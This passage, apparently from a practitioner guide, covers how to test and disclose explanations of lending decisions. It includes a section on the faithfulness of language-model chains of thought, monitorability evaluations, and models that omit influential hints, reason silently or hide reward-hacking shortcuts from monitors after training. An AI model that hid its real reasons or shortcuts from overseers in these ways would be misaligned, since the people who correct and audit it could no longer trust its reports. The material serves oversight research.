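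If the lender's applicant has the same 20% limit, they cannot raise their income by 14, which is a 47% increase, but they could raise it by 4, which is a 13% increase. The spread-adjusted measure, though a sensible default, would therefore have picked the one alternative that the limit rules out. The study suggests asking people for their limits and building them into the search.

People also care more about feasibility than about most other qualities of an explanation. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), about 200 people rated counterfactuals, and feasibility and trust were the best predictors of overall satisfaction. However, people can be satisfied with advice in a survey and still find it hard to follow.

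A subtler problem is that inputs affect one another. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, object that counterfactuals tell people where they need to get to but not how to get there. If the applicant takes a job that pays 14 more but has to borrow 3 for a car to commute, their score is 500 + 44 − 30 = 514, and the lender refuses them again. Interactions between inputs can also make the advice too demanding. If the applicant earns 10 more and uses some of it to repay 2 of debt, they reach 520 without the full rise of 14.

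Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method naively treats inputs as independent. They defend this for people checking their file for mistakes, because a wrong income figure does not usually cause a wrong debt figure. The defence is good when an explanation is meant to help someone dispute a decision, but not when they will use it as a plan.

The test measures the share of counterfactuals that people judge feasible. The lender could take a sample of past refusals and ask people in similar circumstances whether they could make each change within, say, six months, and what else would change if they did. Published benchmarks cannot replace this test. The standard measures in RecourseBench cover distance, the number of inputs changed and similarity to real cases, but none involves asking a person. They can still identify some infeasible advice. On the credit dataset, three methods changed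 all 20 inputs for applicants scored by the neural network.

### Changes that satisfy only the model

Suppose the applicant borrows 7 from a cousin, pays off that much of their recorded debt and reapplies. The file now shows a debt of 5, so the lender approves the loan. But the applicant still owes 12 in total, plus the new loan. The counterfactual was true, but following it may have left the applicant worse off.

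*Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical university that scores applicants partly on how many books their family owns. Buying 1,000 books would raise an applicant's score without making them a better student.

König and colleagues consider what happens when many people follow such advice. In their example, an employer's model favours software engineers who are active on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Rejected applicants install tools that post automatic updates every day. GitHub activity then no longer predicts skill in the new data, so once the employer retrains the model on that data, following the advice no longer helps applicants.

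König and colleagues used data on college students' grades to simulate what happens when a model is retrained after people follow its counterfactual explanations. A third of the data for the retrained model came from people who had followed the advice. Among those people, the acceptance rate fell by nearly 80% after retraining if they had followed ordinary counterfactuals, but did not change if the advice covered only real causes of good grades. The 80% figure is probably near the upper end, because the simulation deliberately made superficial changes easier than real ones.

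They recommend giving people only advice that would improve their actual qualifications. This is sound, but the lender has to know what causes repayment, which a predictive model does not show. Such advice can also still fail once the model is retrained. König and colleagues construct a case in which rejected applicants all earn a degree, a real cause of skill, but lack the independence of earlier graduates with the same profile. If these applicants make up just 20% of the new data, the retrained model rejects everyone with that profile.

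A lender can test its advice in two stages. Before sending any, it can write down why changing each input it might advise applicants to change should make repayment more likely. Later, it can compare applicants who followed the advice with other borrowers who had the same income and debt. If the first group defaults more often, the changes improved their scores more than their finances.

### Expiry

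If the lender raises its approval line to 525 while the applicant is cutting their debt to 5, their new score of 520 is no longer enough. The other two alternatives also fail, because the search stops at the nearest approved application, which is normally right on the line. A safety margin of 5 points would protect the applicant from this increase, but they would have to cut their debt by 9.5 instead of 7.

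Ahmed and colleagues tested seven methods for generating counterfactuals, most of them designed to withstand changes to the model. They generated counterfactuals for a neural network trained on German credit data, then checked whether they remained valid on a second network trained on a corrected edition of that data. The share that remained valid ranged from 34% to 100% across methods, with four of the seven between 68% and 76%. Because the corrected edition is not a set of later loans, these figures measure how sensitive the counterfactuals are to changes in the training data, but not how quickly they become invalid over time.

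Advice can stop working even if the lender never changes its model. If the applicant's income falls from 30 to 28 while they are paying off debt, they score 518. De Toni and colleagues simulated such drift with a fixed model on three datasets. On the loan data, 92% of ordinary counterfactuals with a small safety margin worked at step 50 of the simulation, 46% at step 60 and only 13% at step 100. A method that forecast the drift still had a 72% success rate at step 100, though its results varied a lot between runs. On census data, the success rate of ordinary counterfactuals fell only from 99% to 88%. The steps do not correspond to months, and the researchers invented the trends, so lenders should not quote these rates as their own.

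A lender that keeps old versions of its model can easily measure how much of last year's advice would still work. It takes the applications it refused a year ago, generates counterfactuals with the model it used then, and checks what share of them today's model would approve. It should count only counterfactuals that the old model would have approved, or it will mistake failed searches for expired advice. It should repeat the test after every retraining, and also with incomes adjusted for how they have typically changed over the year.

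Wachter and colleagues suggest a way to avoid the problem. The lender could keep using the original model for that applicant, or promise by contract to approve the loan if the applicant meets the stated terms within a set period. A promise is far more useful to the applicant than a survival rate. It would also oblige the lender to approve a few loans that its newer model would reject. The lender therefore has a good reason to test how often a new model invalidates its advice before making the promise.

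### Are they easy to act on, and do they give the model away?

Wachter and colleagues argue that counterfactuals help people understand, challenge and change decisions without understanding the model. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, list similar attractions, including that the organisation does not have to disclose its model. But they warn that changes to a model's inputs may not correspond to actions in the real world, and that making explanations useful can conflict with keeping the model hidden.

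According to the review of earlier studies in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026), people generally find counterfactuals more actionable than lists of important inputs, especially after a refusal. However, a counterfactual that does not fit someone's needs may be worse than such a list. Counterfactuals therefore need to pass the feasibility test to keep their main advantage.

How much a counterfactual reveals depends on the model. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that for a model based on a weighted sum, one exact counterfactual can be enough to recover the whole decision rule. For the invented lender, the nearest of all approved applications by straight-line distance has an income of 32.8 and debt of 6.4, changes of +2.8 and −5.6. An applicant who knows which distance the lender used can infer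 from the ratio of these changes that debt counts twice as much as income, in the opposite direction. Since 32.8 − 2 × 6.4 = 20, they can work out that the lender approves anyone whose income minus twice their debt is at least 20.

Otto and colleagues show that when distance is measured as the total change, recovering the rule takes up to one more counterfactual than the number of inputs, so up to three for this lender. This gives a lender worried about copying a reason to prefer that measure, but it doesn't show which advice is best for the applicant.

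Complex models are harder to copy, but attackers can still copy them. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) presents an attack that uses optimal counterfactuals to build copies of tree ensembles that make exactly the same decisions as the originals. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks, describes another attack that matched about 93% of a model's decisions on census data after 1,000 queries. Copying was even easier when each query returned several varied counterfactuals.

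But an applicant who receives one letter cannot make 1,000 queries. The risk comes mainly from online tools that let anyone test unlimited invented applications, and a lender can restrict those tools without removing useful alternatives from its letters. A lender whose model is a simple weighted sum should assume that applicants who compare letters can work out the rule.

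## Testing what language models say about their own reasoning

SHAP, LIME and counterfactual searches all run a model on altered inputs and record how its output changes. A language model can write an explanation without doing this. The text is fluent and easy to produce, but a lender still has to test it before showing it to anyone.

Suppose the invented lender replaces its formula with a language model. The model reads an applicant's file, including income, debt and any notes from staff, and recommends approval or refusal. A loan officer sees the recommendation and an explanation, but no longer has a one-line formula to check the explanation against.

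### What the loan officer might be reading

The explanation could be the model's chain of thought, a summary of it, a justification written after the answer, or a list of sources. These can look similar on screen, but they fail in different ways.

Developers train "reasoning models" to write at length before they answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this training generally rewards good final answers without directly supervising the written reasoning, or chain of thought, so it favours whatever text helps the model reach those answers. The chain of thought is therefore connected to the answer, and on hard problems the model may depend on it as working memory. But the model can also do part of the work internally, and this training provides no incentive to write that part down.

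According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary of the chain of thought instead of the full text. A five-line summary could easily omit a branch manager's note that is mentioned only once in 3,000 words of reasoning. A study of the full reasoning therefore does not establish that the summary is faithful, so a deployer that receives only summaries has to test the summaries.

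A justification written after the answer has a weaker connection to it, because the model already has the answer and can produce an argument for it however it was reached. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying digits was a justification of this kind. Users may not recognise such justifications. Palod and colleagues suspect that the readable commentary from OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, which is separate from the models' actual intermediate text, may also come after the answer.

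Some systems that cite sources search for documents and write an answer from them, while others may write the answer first and look for support later. In both cases, a citation is evidence that a claim is true, not evidence of why the model made it. The lender's model could cite the lending policy on debt for a refusal that depended on the manager's note. A big advantage of citations is that the officer can open them. The lender can also remove the cited passage and run the file again. If the recommendation stays the same, the model did not need that passage, although another document may have contained the same information.

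### The hint test

The basic test of faithfulness plants a cause that the lender knows about and checks whether the explanation mentions it:

1. Collect files that the model recommends approving.
2. Add a sentence that favours a refusal and should carry no weight, such as "The branch manager expects us to turn this one down." Leave everything else unchanged.
3. Run the files again and keep those where the recommendation switches to refusal.
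4. Count how many of the explanations give the manager's view as a reason. Repeating the sentence without saying that it mattered does not count.
5. Run the original files again without the sentence, to find out how many recommendations switch by chance.

Suppose the lender starts with 200 files, and 60 switch to refusal when it adds the sentence. If 15 of the 60 explanations acknowledge the manager's view, the rate is 15 ÷ 60 = 25%. But suppose 12 of the 200 also switch when the lender reruns them without the sentence. Then about 12 of the 60 would probably have switched anyway, so their explanations didn't need to acknowledge the manager's view. Excluding them leaves about 48 explanations and a rate of up to 15 ÷ 48 = 31%. At either rate, most of the explanations omit the sentence that changed the recommendation.

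A good result is harder to interpret because a model's explanations may always mention a manager's opinion but still omit the influence of the applicant's postcode or the order of the documents. The lender should therefore repeat the test with the influences it worries about most.

Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they rearranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. Accuracy on 13 sets of reasoning tasks fell by as much as 36% for GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

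Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the exercise in 2025 with reasoning models and six kinds of hint, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a loan officer should not assume that a longer one is more likely to disclose what influenced the answer. The method is still good, but all of these models are now old, so the percentages should not go into a disclosure about a current one.

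### From mentioning a hint to monitoring a model

Developers have since moved towards the broader question of whether someone who reads the chain of thought can tell what the model is doing, which they call *monitorability*. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. Some use hints, and a second model, the monitor, reads the text and judges whether the hint changed the first model's behaviour. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions and check whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took. A third group checks whether the monitor can predict something about the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

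*Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind these evaluations, scores them with a simple product:

score = true positive rate × true negative rate

If the monitor catches 80% of the cases where the hint mattered and correctly clears 90% of the rest, its score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears none of the cases where the hint didn't matter.

Chance switches are a problem here, as they were for the lender's 60 files. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets, along with scoring code and a method for reducing the influence of cases where noise dominates. A deployer with some engineers could therefore run a version of the hint evaluations on a model whose reasoning it can see.

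In almost every setting, monitoring the chain of thought was much more effective than monitoring only the model's actions and final outputs. Models were also easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. OpenAI judged most leading reasoning models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". However, monitorability was very low on one task about sycophancy, where a model shifts its answer to please the user. This is a concern for the lender, because an officer who types "I'm leaning towards refusing" before asking for a recommendation creates much the same situation.

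The researchers also asked the models afterwards whether the hint had mattered. This helped the monitor, but less so when it could read only the reply and not the new chain of thought that came before it. A customer who asks a chatbot "why did you say that?" gets only the reply. OpenAI calls these results preliminary, and the models it tested, up to GPT-5 Thinking, are no longer current. Still, a deployer should not treat a follow-up question as a way to find out why a model gave its answer.

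An explanation can be unfaithful even when a system scores well on monitorability. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from all the available evidence, what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. A chain of thought can reveal a plan to cheat and still omit half the reasons for refusing an ordinary application. Developers mostly measure monitorability to catch misbehaviour, and few of the published figures cover the reasons an applicant needs.

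### Models are writing less of it down

In March 2026, OpenAI reported some reassuring evidence that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their chains of thought when instructed to, and that further training after the initial stage made them worse at it. Results from later in the year are less reassuring.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, November 2026) examined two abilities that would make a model's written reasoning less informative. The first is solving problems without writing any reasoning, which improves as models get better at predicting text during initial training and with some changes to their architecture. The second is controlling what the reasoning contains, which can increase with reinforcement learning and with training on model-generated text. OpenAI describes both as "imperfect proxies" for monitorability but concludes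 that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

AISI found similar results when it tested new models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. According to 凤凰网's coverage, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working, including some that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models solved this way would take about six.

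Weighing a loan applicant's income against their debt is much easier than solving a 40-minute competition problem, so a current model may be able to decide to refuse the loan before it writes anything. It would then not need its chain of thought to reach the decision, and the text could read like a justification. The tests show that models can do this in mathematics, but how often they do it on loan files is unknown. The lender would have to run its own hint test to get even a rough estimate.

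A deployer has some influence over how easily a model's reasoning can be monitored. OpenAI found in 2025 that a smaller model reasoning for longer could come close to a larger model's performance while being easier to monitor. This approach requires more computation and gives slightly worse results, a trade-off the company calls a "monitorability tax". It may be well worth accepting for a lender that makes a few hundred decisions a day, though somebody should first check that the 2025 result holds for current models.

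Providers could also give more warning. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that as models get better at predicting text, they reliably do more reasoning that they don't write down, and asks all the leading developers to publish how the two are related in their own models, as OpenAI has. The lack of a warning in an older document is only weak evidence that there was nothing to warn about. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its chain of thought than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark for measuring such control did not exist.

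### When training cleans up the text

Training can also make a chain of thought look better without improving the behaviour it describes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task properly) to the model's written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes, describes a training run in which signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% while terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. Someone reading only the reasoning would have thought the problem was going away. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions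 of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention them less. This was one small run and no part of it went into a released model, so 36.4% is not an estimate for Gemini 4 Argon or anything else a lender could buy.

OpenAI has had similar accidents, apparently with milder results. It concluded that grading the chains of thought of some of its models was unlikely to have had substantial effects. An outside reviewer at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused about deploying those models. The damage therefore probably depends on details that a deployer cannot see, so the deployer has to ask the provider whether training ever rewarded or penalised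 the reasoning text.

It may be possible to train in the other direction. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this with mutual information:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

- C is the chain of thought and Y is the output.
- H(Y) is how uncertain a reader is about the output beforehand.
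- H(Y | C) is how uncertain the reader still is after reading the chain of thought.

If the lender's model refuses half of all applicants, H(Y) is 1 bit. Reasoning that always lets the reader predict the result scores 1, and reasoning that doesn't help scores 0. The researchers tried the method on three models whose chains of thought had become less informative, and monitorability improved in each.

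This is encouraging, but it does not guarantee that the stated reasons are faithful. A chain of thought that ends "the debt is too high, so refuse" predicts the refusal perfectly, even if the manager's note caused it. The hint test would detect the note's influence, which the formula alone would miss.

### Reading the model's internal activity

If models write down less of their reasoning, researchers can look inside them instead. Researchers at Anthropic have developed a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which translates the activity in a model's middle layers into words. A Jacobian is a table of numbers that records how much each part of a later result changes when each part of an earlier one changes slightly. The J-lens averages these tables over many positions in text. Multiplying the activity at one layer by this average gives a list of concepts that the model seems to be representing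 at that point.

The method appeals to the lender because it can identify files that someone should review again, such as one where the written reasoning covers only debt but the reading from a middle layer keeps producing "manager".

The readings are noisy, though, because some positions in the text contribute poor data that corrupts the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a new version, the J++ lens, which sorts the activity at each layer into clusters, calculates a separate table for each cluster and learns how much weight to give it. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. The new lens also filters out spurious words. It was more reliable than the original at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, but the researchers ask readers to treat the work like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

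Even a perfect reading of a model's internal activity would not show which concepts affected its recommendation, since a model can represent a concept without using it. "Manager" might appear only because the file contains the word. To test whether the concept affected the recommendation, a researcher would have to change that activity and see whether the recommendation changed, or delete the note and run the file again, which is much easier.

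Anthropic already uses tools that translate internal activity into text as a basis for monitors on its deployed models, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. If a company with full access to its own model will not rely mainly on these tools, a deployer should not present their output to a customer as the true reason for a decision. Most deployers could not use the tools anyway, because they rent the model and have no access to its internal activity. Those that run an openly available model can experiment with the J++ lens, as the researchers have released its code.

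### What system cards disclose

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model, covering its abilities, risks and test results. It is the closest thing most deployers get to a disclosure about the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, openly reports a decline. The cards from Anthropic and Google also contain useful admissions, but of different kinds, so a deployer cannot compare the cards to find out which model's written reasoning is most faithful.

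| Model | What the developer discloses | What a deployer still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Its chain of thought contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models | Whether its reasons for an ordinary decision are complete |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | It is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning | How often it does this on the deployer's own task |
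| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | In a separate small run, a penalty on written reasoning made unmentioned shortcuts more common | How faithful Argon's own reasoning is |

These statements are also hard to find. Anthropic's is in section 6.6.4.10 of its card, according to Lindsey, and Google's is in section 3.4.5.2, within a chapter on loss of control. A bank employee deciding whether to trust the explanation under a loan recommendation would be unlikely to look there. US bank supervisors offer little help either, since their 2026 guidance on model risk excludes generative AI.

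The cards are written for people who worry about a model misbehaving, and deployers have to translate them. "Less monitorable than its predecessor" means, for the loan officer, that the explanation on the screen may leave out more than last year's did. A deployer should pass on at least the following:

- **What the text is.** The officer needs to know whether it is a chain of thought, a summary, a later justification or a set of sources, and whether the same model wrote it.
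- **What it can leave out.** The lender's own hint test is the best evidence here. "In our test, the explanation omitted a manager's comment in most of the cases where the comment changed the recommendation" is far more use to an officer than "AI can make mistakes".
- **Which version the lender tested.** A result for one model says little about its replacement, and nothing at all if the provider has since changed how it summarises the reasoning.
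- **What the officer can check instead.** Figures in the file and cited passages are checkable. The officer can also correct or remove a fact and run the recommendation again.

Palod and colleagues found in an experiment that this kind of text can be persuasive even when the answer is wrong, so the officer has to receive the warning along with the explanation.

An applicant needs more than a warning. If the model's stated reason for refusal is debt, the lender should reduce the debt in a copy of the file and run the copy through the model several times before citing debt in a letter. If the recommendation changes to approval, the lender has evidence that debt made a difference. If the recommendation is still refusal, a second reason may be enough by itself, or the explanation may be wrong, and the lender should find out which before writing to the applicant. If it cannot, it should not use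 the language model to make the decision.

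## Writing the disclosure

Most of the people who need the results of a lender's tests on its explanation method will see only the disclosure. The disclosure has to give a validator, a loan officer and an applicant different amounts of detail about the same facts, without leading any of them to a conclusion that the tests do not support.

### What to include

A full disclosure covers eight points:

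1. **The question the explanation answers.** "Why did this applicant score lower than a typical approved applicant?" and "What would have changed the decision?" have different answers. A reader who does not know which one the lender asked will assume one.
2. **What the explanation does not show.** It usually does not show that the decision was fair, or that the inputs it names cause people to repay. Verma, Lahiri and colleagues (2021), in *Pitfalls of Explainable ML*, point out that most methods do not give causal explanations. Readers easily take them as causal anyway.
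3. **The method, version, settings and reference data.** The name of a method is not enough, because software can depart from the general idea. LIME's standard software, for example, groups numbers into bands and later picks random values within each band, which makes the results less stable.
4. **Test results with numbers.** A reader can weigh "the main reason changed for 110 of 500 refused applicants" but can do nothing with "results may vary".
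5. **Known disagreement with other methods.** Verma and colleagues found no agreed measure for choosing between similar methods, so a lender can explain its choice but cannot call it the best.
6. **Cases where nobody should use the explanation.** These include types of application that the lender never tested.
7. **How long it stays valid.** This means a date, plus any events that would end it sooner.
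8. **Whom to ask and how to contest the decision.** The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) wants customers to be able to correct the data behind a decision and ask for a human to intervene, according to IAIS's *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025).

### Writing for what readers will assume

The second point is the hardest, because nobody can list everything an explanation does not show. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* suggests starting from the conclusions readers are likely to draw.

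Its example is a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in the bank. A lender refuses her a loan and tells her to increase her balance to $14,000. She decides to earn more and save $5,000 a year for two years. Her plan assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough, and that being older and better paid won't count against her. She may also assume that the lender gives similar people similar advice. All of these assumptions can be false with a complex model, even though the counterfactual is true.

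An explanation card shows, next to the explanation, whether such assumptions hold. The sample card comes from a decision tree trained on German loan data. It advises an applicant to open a savings account and put 100 marks in it. The advice still holds with larger savings, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account. Other loans and housing make no difference, but a change in job or number of dependants might. To write the card, the provider looks for a range for each input such that the model approves every application whose inputs all fall within their ranges. Those ranges can be very narrow, so the card has to state them.

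The card also shows two things that the advice alone would have hidden. Opening a bank account could spoil the next application, and the card describes similar applicants as "younger than 26.5 years", which suggests that the tree treats older people differently. Lenders should review their own cards before applicants see them. The paper leaves user studies to future work, so it is still unknown whether cards prevent misreadings.

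### What existing formats cover

The most thorough format for explanation methods is still an old one. Sokol and Flach (2019), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, list 36 items under five dimensions:

- *functional*: which models, data and problems the method suits
- *operational*: how people use it, what they need to know, and whether it is causal
- *usability*: whether explanations are truthful, general, actionable and brief, among other qualities
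- *safety*: what explanations leak, how people could misuse them, and whether they are stable
- *validation*: which user studies and synthetic experiments support the method

In their completed sheet for LIME, they warn that its explanations may be unstable. The sheet describes LIME in general, so it doesn't show how often a lender's own letters would change. A lender could attach such a sheet to its disclosure, but would have to add its own results.

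*Model cards*, also from 2019, summarise a model's intended use, performance and limitations. Financial firms use them for credit scoring models, according to *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025). A model card can be complete without mentioning explanations. Adding explanations under "limitations" may not help much, since that section is often missing or incomplete, according to an analysis of many cards cited in *MetaGAI* (2026).

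The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles for explainable AI in 2021. Two of them are relevant to disclosure, though neither comes with a template. *Explanation accuracy* requires an explanation to reflect correctly how the system produced its output, whether or not the output is right. *Knowledge limits* requires a system to operate only in the conditions it was designed for and when its confidence in its output is high enough. This second principle covers only the system, so a lender has to extend it to the explanation method, which can fail on cases that the model handles well.

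The main recent standard is ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models*, published in September 2025. The March draft has an annex on concerns and limitations, including over-interpretation, excessively persuasive explanations and privacy. The annex is informative, meaning that nobody has to follow it. European standards bodies are still writing the standards that will support the AI Act.

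In *Evaluating Explainability*, four employees of the US Food and Drug Administration describe a card they designed for medical devices (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025). The card has a section for limitations and known failures, followed by results for consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness, in that order. An explanation has to pass the first three evaluations before doctors spend time evaluating its usefulness. The team demonstrated those three on heatmaps for synthetic mammograms and found that changing the radiation dose or rotating the image could noticeably alter a heatmap while the model's accuracy stayed stable.

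Testing plausibility before faithfulness is a problem for lenders. Plausibility here means agreement with human experts, so a faithful explanation of a faulty model can fail at this second step. Lago and colleagues describe such a case, in which a heatmap correctly shows that a model relies on patient information in the background of the image. A lender should test faithfulness first and treat a faithful but implausible explanation as a warning about the model.

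*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) proposes a narrower document that records how someone measured an explanation's quality and when that measurement is valid. The document would make a useful appendix to the disclosure.

| Format | What it describes | What a lender still has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | The model | Everything about the explanation |
| Explainability Fact Sheet | An explanation method in general | Its own settings, test results and expiry date |
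| NIST principles | What a good explanation system does | The whole document |
| ISO/IEC specification | Approaches, methods and general concerns | Its own facts and results |
| FDA employees' card | A method in one medical use, with test results | Pass marks, an expiry date and a way to contest |
| Evaluation card | How someone measured explanation quality | What the results mean for each reader |
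| Explanation card | One explanation and the conclusions it supports | An expiry date and a way to contest |

None of these formats covers all eight points. The explanation card is the best starting point for an applicant, and the Fact Sheet is the best one for a validator.

### Three texts from one set of facts

A one-line formula needs no explanation method, so suppose the invented lender has replaced it with a large set of decision trees. The new model uses income, debt and time at the current address. It gives the applicant with an income of 30 and debt of 12 the same score as before, 506, and the lender still approves at 520. **Every figure, date and contact detail in the three texts is invented.**

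**Technical sheet for validators (all figures invented)**

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Why did this applicant score lower than the average approved applicant? |
| Not shown | Whether the score is right or fair, what causes repayment, or what the applicant would gain by changing an input |
| Method | Interventional TreeSHAP, calculated exactly, on the score from model 4.2. Reference data: 2,000 applicants approved in the year to June 2026, average score 552 |
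| This case | Income −28, debt −15, time at address −3. Against all applicants (average score 530): debt −13, income −9, time at address −2 |
| Tests on 500 refusals | Switching the reference data to all applicants changed the main reason for 110 (22%) and the top two, in either order, for 20 (4%) |
| Planted shortcut | The method ranked it first in 48 of 50 cases |
| Other methods | LIME gave a different top two for 70 of the 500 (14%). Cause unknown |
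| Advice | Debt of 5 gives a score of 523. The model also approved all 1,000 random applications with debt up to 5, income from 29 to 100 and at least the same time at address |
| Do not use for | Joint applications (untested), or anyone whose top two reasons depend on the reference data. The system flags these cases and a credit officer investigates |
| Valid until | 31 March 2027, or any change to the model, cut-off, settings or reference data. The lender honours advice already sent until that date |
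| Contact | Head of model validation. Disputes go to the credit review team |

**Note on the loan officer's screen (all figures invented)**

> The applicant scored 506, and we approve at 520. Income and debt lowered this score most. Reviewers should ignore the order of these two reasons, because it reverses if we compare the applicant with everyone who applied instead of those we approved. The reasons describe what the model did and are not evidence that a refusal is right. Reviewers should check both figures against the applicant's documents and, if one is wrong, correct it and run the score again. They can override the model but must record why. They should not use these reasons for joint applications. Model validation can answer questions at extension 000.

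**Paragraph in the refusal letter (all figures invented)**

> We have not approved your loan. Our scoring model gave your application 506 points, and we lend at 520 or more. The main reasons were your income (30,000) and your debt (12,000). We can't say which mattered more, because that depends on whom we compare you with. We would have approved the loan if your total debt had been 5,000 and everything else had been the same. If you reduce your debt to 5,000 by 31 March 2027, still earn at least 29,000 and have not moved home, we will approve the same loan. Paying off this debt with new borrowing will not count. These reasons explain our decision, but they do not prove that you would have failed to repay. If a figure is wrong or you disagree with the decision, you can call 000 and ask for a person to review it.

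The letter leaves out the attributions because an applicant who saw "income −28" next to a shortfall of 14 points could easily conclude that income alone caused the denial. It also leaves out the 22%, because a general rate is useful mainly when nobody knows whether a particular applicant is affected. Here the lender knows that the applicant is affected and can tell them directly.

The condition about moving home comes from the limits within which the lender tested its advice. Without it, the applicant might move somewhere cheaper to pay off the debt faster and lose the loan as a result.

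### Rewriting the insurance supervisors' sentence

IAIS's paper includes a sample SHAP-based explanation for an insurance customer. In it, the premium "was influenced primarily by your driving history (40% impact)", followed by vehicle type (30%) and location (20%). The paper says in a footnote that insurers should consider and document the limitations of such tools, but the customer does not see it.

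Besides implying that a clean driving record would cut the premium by 40%, the sentence can mislead in other ways. The paper does not explain how it arrived at the percentages, but one common way is to ignore the plus and minus signs and divide each attribution by their total. These two invented customers would then get exactly the same sentence:

| Invented figures | Customer A | Customer B |
|---|---|---|
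| Average premium | 600 | 600 |
| Driving history | +80 | +120 |
| Vehicle type | +60 | −90 |
| Location | +40 | +60 |
| Everything else | +20 | −30 |
| Premium | 800 | 660 |

The phrase "30% impact" does not show that customer B's vehicle made the insurance cheaper. For customer A, the 40% is a share of the 200 by which the premium exceeds the average, so it amounts to 80, or 10% of the premium. The sentence does not mention the average, and its percentages add up to only 90, without explaining the rest.

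A better version for customer A, again with invented figures, would be:

> Your premium is 800 a year. Our average customer pays 600. In our pricing model, 80 of the difference comes from your driving history, 60 from your vehicle, 40 from where you live and 20 from other details. These amounts compare you with our average customer and are not what you would save by changing something. For example, without your speeding conviction, your premium would be 690. If any of your details are wrong, you can call 000 and we will correct them and recalculate.

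Removing the conviction saves 110, not 80, because a clean record is better than the average one. The insurer can only find this out by running the model again. If it hasn't, it should leave out the example and keep the warning.

The same table in IAIS's paper includes an example of a chatbot telling a customer that it is 85% confident in its answer. That number is useful only if about 85% of such answers are right. Bhatt and colleagues report that participants in the 2020 workshop asked for uncertainty to appear next to explanations, but also warn that a model's stated confidence often doesn't match its accuracy. An insurer should check that the two match before showing customers the figure.

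### Detail against readability

If the lender puts everything in one document, nobody can later claim that it hid something. But a loan officer with a queue of applications won't read 36 items. Lago and colleagues cite an experiment in which people took 140% longer to answer questions with a detailed diagram than with an ordinary heatmap. Adding interactive arrows to the diagram cut response times by 30% and raised accuracy by 30%, so the layout mattered as well as the amount of information.

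A layered disclosure is therefore the better choice, with the letter or screen note on top and the technical sheet underneath. However, awkward facts can end up only in the lower layers. To prevent this, any limitation that could change what a reader does next has to be visible in the top layer without a click. The lower layers can hold the evidence for it.

Separate texts can also become inconsistent. If someone updates the technical sheet but not the letter, the lender makes two different statements about the same model. Filling all three texts from a single record avoids most of this. Software can produce explanation cards this way too, by inserting calculated values into a template. A person still has to read some of the results, because filling in a template doesn't check whether the text makes sense.

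Anyone who receives the short version should be able to ask for the longer one. An applicant's adviser may well want the reference data, even if the applicant doesn't.

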